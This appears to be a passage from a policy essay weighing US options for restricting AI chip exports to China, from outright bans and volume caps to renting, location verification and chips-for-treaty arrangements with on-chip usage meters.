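A small chance of enormous stakes can raise the average enough to change the result. If there is a 1 percent chance that a month is worth $1 trillion and a 99 percent chance that it is worth $5 billion, the average is about $15 billion, which is enough to reverse the second case. But the same reasoning applies to r. If controls make a $5 trillion war 1 percentage point more likely, they add $50 billion to the expected cost, and selling is again the better choice. An argument that counts remote catastrophes only when they support one policy will nearly always favour that policy.

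Finally, the test includes only American gains and losses, which an American official may accept but a reader outside the United States has no reason to. It leaves out the effects on Chinese dissidents, Taiwanese voters and Indian companies that want cheap models.

### Seven instruments

The United States can restrict chips in ways that affect a, b, s and r differently. What a government can undo if it turns out to be wrong also matters.

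| Instrument | Who would choose it | What Washington can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Someone who values each month highly and thinks controls barely help Huawei | It can resume sales, but some customers may have left |
| Threshold that rises with China's own chips | Someone who wants to compete with Huawei without improving the best chips China can get | Future sales only |
| Sales with a charge or volume cap | Someone who thinks a month is worth little, or is unsure | Future sales only |
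| Renting instead of selling | Someone who wants the revenue and the power to cut China off | Access to the chips, but not the models already trained on them |
| Equipment controls only | Someone who expects a contest lasting decades | Future machines, and the servicing of old ones |
| Location checks | Almost anyone who wants some buyers to have chips and others not | Nearly everything, since much of the system is software |
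| Exports conditional on a verified agreement | Someone who mainly fears the race itself | Future deliveries, and perhaps the use of earlier ones |

### Banning sales

Under a full ban, BIS would refuse every licence for AI chips above a low threshold. No bill close to passing goes that far. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The Act also covers Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The House has added it, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress is expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

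If the United States bans chip sales to China this year, it can still allow them next year, but it can't take back chips it has already sold. An official who is unsure about v and expects to know more soon therefore has a reason to wait before selling. The argument is weaker if Chinese developers switch to Huawei in the meantime, since many of them won't switch back.

The obvious problem with a complete ban is smuggling, which may already have supplied about a third of China's compute. Supporters can reply that a ban doesn't have to stop every chip to be useful, since smuggled chips presumably cost more and come without help from Nvidia's engineers. A complete ban would also be easier to enforce than licensed sales, because any recent Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre would be illegal. Once China has hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s, investigators have to work out which chips arrived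 legally.

### Following China's own chips

BIS could let Nvidia sell any chip about as good as the best that Chinese companies mass-produce, so that the threshold would rise as Huawei improved instead of staying fixed. Sales would take customers and revenue from Huawei, which might reduce b. Chinese developers would never get an individual chip much better than they could buy at home. The United States would return to something like the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

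But this rule limits how good the chips are, not how many China gets, and Huawei's main weakness is quantity. Suppose Huawei can make 600,000 chips a year and Nvidia sells China another 600,000 that are equally good. Chinese companies would have no better chips than before, but the country's supply of new compute would double. If this continued until China's total compute had doubled, the earlier catch-up formula implies that the American lead would shrink by a little over three months.

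The natural answer is to add a volume cap tied to Chinese production. BIS would then have to estimate Huawei's output, which is harder than checking a chip's specifications, and both Huawei and Nvidia would gain if BIS overestimated it. Nvidia would also design chips just below the threshold, as it did with the H20, but that matters less here because the rule would intend China to have those chips.

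### Charging for chips or capping them

The January 2026 rule for the H200 caps the volume of chips sold to China, and the US government takes 25 percent of the proceeds. The cap limits how much compute China gets, but the 25 percent charge only raises money for the Treasury unless it increases the price enough to reduce purchases.

At $30,000 each, 100,000 H200s would sell for $3 billion, and the government's share would be $750 million. The chips would add about 5 percent to China's compute, if it has around 2 million H100-equivalents. Under the earlier formula, with its illustrative inputs, that would shorten the American lead by about a week. By this rough calculation, the government's share makes up for the lost lead only if a month of lead is worth less than about $3 billion. Even if the whole $3 billion counted as an American gain, the sale would be worthwhile only if a month were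 worth less than about $13 billion. These figures assume that the chips are spread among Chinese developers much as their existing ones are. If a single laboratory got them all, the lead would shrink considerably more.

They also leave out Huawei's loss of customers, which is Huang's main reason for favoring this policy. The money from the sales is too small to justify them for anyone who values the lead highly, so his case has to rest on b.

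Critics can object that a charge gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, and the danger is real because finance ministries get used to revenue. Congress could reduce it by setting the cap in law and leaving BIS to decide only who may buy. It could also put American buyers first, as the GAIN AI Act would have done. Huang endorsed that principle in his December statement, but according to The Business Times, Nvidia led the lobbying that removed the bill from the defence package last year. Nvidia may have objected to the bill's mechanism rather than its aim, but the episode is a reason to put the principle in law.

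### Renting instead of selling

If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or Texas, the operator can cut off its access the same day. The operator also knows how many chips the customer uses, how much power they draw and how they are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using such signals recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

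Renting chips particularly appeals to people who mainly fear China's armed forces. The Cairo Review argues that no government would let companies with military links process sensitive data in a foreign cloud. If so, rented chips are of little direct use for choosing military targets, while chips located in China could be used for anything. The Chinese military could still copy a model that a civilian company had trained abroad.

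The main weakness of renting chips to Chinese developers is that they can download their trained models before anyone cuts off their access. Washington can therefore block future training runs but can't take back models that have already been downloaded. Feith complains that most of the strategic benefit goes to China even though the chips stay outside it.

One reply is to rent out chips for inference and small experiments but not for large training runs. The November rule on remote access does this crudely, by requiring a licence only for larger amounts of compute. The limit is low compared with what Chinese companies had been planning. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that ByteDance was working with a Malaysian company on a project with about 36,000 B200s, costing more than $2.5 billion. The project would have over 100 times the compute that a data centre can provide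 without a licence. A government that favoured renting could license such projects on condition that the operator monitored them, which would give it more control over ByteDance's computing than it gets by approving the sale of 100,000 H200s.

### Withholding only the machines

The United States could sell China chips while blocking it from buying the equipment to make its own. Equipment controls mainly affect b, because China can't easily turn demand for Huawei's chips into more chips without better factories. Chip sales would keep s low. Feith, who wants both kinds of control, says equipment controls may be the most important of all. ChinaTalk asks whether the argument over chip sales is a "red herring", given how little the Trump administration has done about equipment.

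The MATCH Act would apply the equipment controls to all of China instead of to listed companies. The United States would give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules, according to Faisal, and then use its own law against foreign suppliers. Companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft of the act banned such servicing outright. Controlling servicing is the only practical way to affect machines that China has already bought.

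The policy could fail the way critics say chip controls fail, by creating a Chinese industry to replace the imports. According to the Internet Governance Project, Chinese suppliers' share of China's equipment market rose from below 15 percent before the American controls to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Since December 2025, Chinese factories that want approval to expand have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

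However, those shares are highest for steps such as etching, where Chinese companies were already fairly good. They are weak evidence about the most advanced lithography. China also imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment, so it still relies heavily on foreign machines. The purchasing rule suggests that Beijing would replace those machines even if it could buy them freely. Chinese toolmakers will probably keep improving under either policy, but they have much further to go than Chinese chip designers.

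Allies would bear much of the cost. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, and Beijing could retaliate against anyone who cuts it off. ChinaTalk argues that a law would make retaliation against the United States less likely than a regulation would, because the president could tell Xi that he had no choice. That seems optimistic, since China could still punish American companies in the hope that Congress would change the law or that the president would enforce it weakly.

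American companies have interests in this policy too. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act. Micron competes with Chinese memory makers that need the chipmaking machines the act would restrict.

### Checking where chips are

A location check works because signals can't travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a request and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip between a server in Johor and a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least about 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives sooner, the chip must be closer.

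Nvidia has built a system of this kind called Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data from the servers. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the millions in use. On 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the system, but gave no start date. The Chip Security Act would make location tracking or inventory monitoring compulsory for advanced chips shipped abroad.

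CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably distinguish Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen. American law treats both as China, so the error matters more for Beijing's rules than for Washington's.

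A smuggler could disconnect the chips so that they no longer respond to location checks, but the missing responses would show investigators which data centre to visit. Today, investigators may not learn for years that chips are missing. Location checks can't detect remote access, because a chip in Johor that serves a customer in Beijing is still where it is supposed to be. But they make every other rule easier to enforce, including one that lets trusted countries buy freely. That is probably why people who disagree about China can support them. However, the Chinese government may treat any tracking feature as a reason not to buy American chips.

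### Chips in exchange for an agreement

Someone who thinks racing is the main danger could use chips to end the race. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would work in three steps:

1. Each country regulates its frontier developers, for example by requiring a risk assessment before a large training run.
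2. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, certifies that the regulation works.
3. Only countries with a certificate may import advanced chips.

Belfield points out that unusually few companies supply AI chips. Each item on the main control list for nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. A handful of governments could therefore set the terms for everyone else. The proposal also gives countries a reason to join that most safety agreements lack, because only members get chips.

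Offering chips in exchange for an agreement would work better on Brazil than on China. Chips are useful in bargaining only if the other government wants them, and Beijing has been holding back purchases of the H200. It might want Blackwells more, and Feith suggests that some officials there may have been waiting for them. But the offer will lose value as Huawei's chips improve, so anyone who hopes to make this trade has a reason to start soon.

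Negotiators would also have to decide who moves first. Triolo wants to ease controls on inference chips early to build trust. Someone closer to Amodei's view would keep the controls until China accepted the terms. In 2025 Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, and Beijing reacted with suspicion. That was the closest thing to a trial of Triolo's approach, but it was a poor test of whether concessions build trust because Washington had openly presented the sale as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent.

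Delivering chips in instalments would avoid some of the problem. The United States could, for example, release 50,000 chips every three months as long as inspectors reported that China was keeping its side of the agreement. China would have a reason to comply as long as it expected another delivery. If the agreement collapsed, China would keep the chips it had already received, so early deliveries should be small.

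The United States would also have to accept limits, because China is unlikely to restrict its developers in return for second-best chips while OpenAI and Anthropic face no new limits. An American who thinks each month of lead is worth $20 billion will therefore dislike this policy, even if China keeps every promise.

### How to verify an agreement

Some monitoring is possible now. Infrared cameras can spot undeclared data centres by their heat, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. But electricity use doesn't show what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that weather simulations and financial models can look similar, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

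Inspectors would learn more from a meter inside each chip that counted the chip's calculations. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on the chip keep a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it gets a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The supplier would still have bargaining power after delivery because it could refuse to renew the licence.

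Beijing would dislike a chip that Washington could switch off. An international agency could issue the licences instead, and the makers could publish the design of the security circuits for Chinese engineers to inspect. Neither step would help if China didn't trust the factory to follow the published design. Ansari suggests a more modest standard, already used by nuclear inspectors, under which the other side can detect tampering in time to respond, even if it can't be prevented.

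Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began today, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chipmaking may by then be less concentrated in a few companies, in which case nobody could insist that all chips have meters. Chips sold before then, and any that Huawei makes without meters, would need other kinds of inspection.

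Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model from today will take about 1/420 of the compute in five and a half years. An agreement would have to lower its limits every year, or inspectors would be monitoring large data centres while a developer reached the same ability in a small one. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could train models on chips scattered across many sites.

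For these reasons, a first agreement would probably have to rely on things inspectors can already check, such as the number of chips in declared data centres, their power use and the operators' records. Inspectors might catch a secret training run on 100,000 chips but miss one on 1,000. How much that matters depends on what a developer can do with 1,000 chips, which changes every year.
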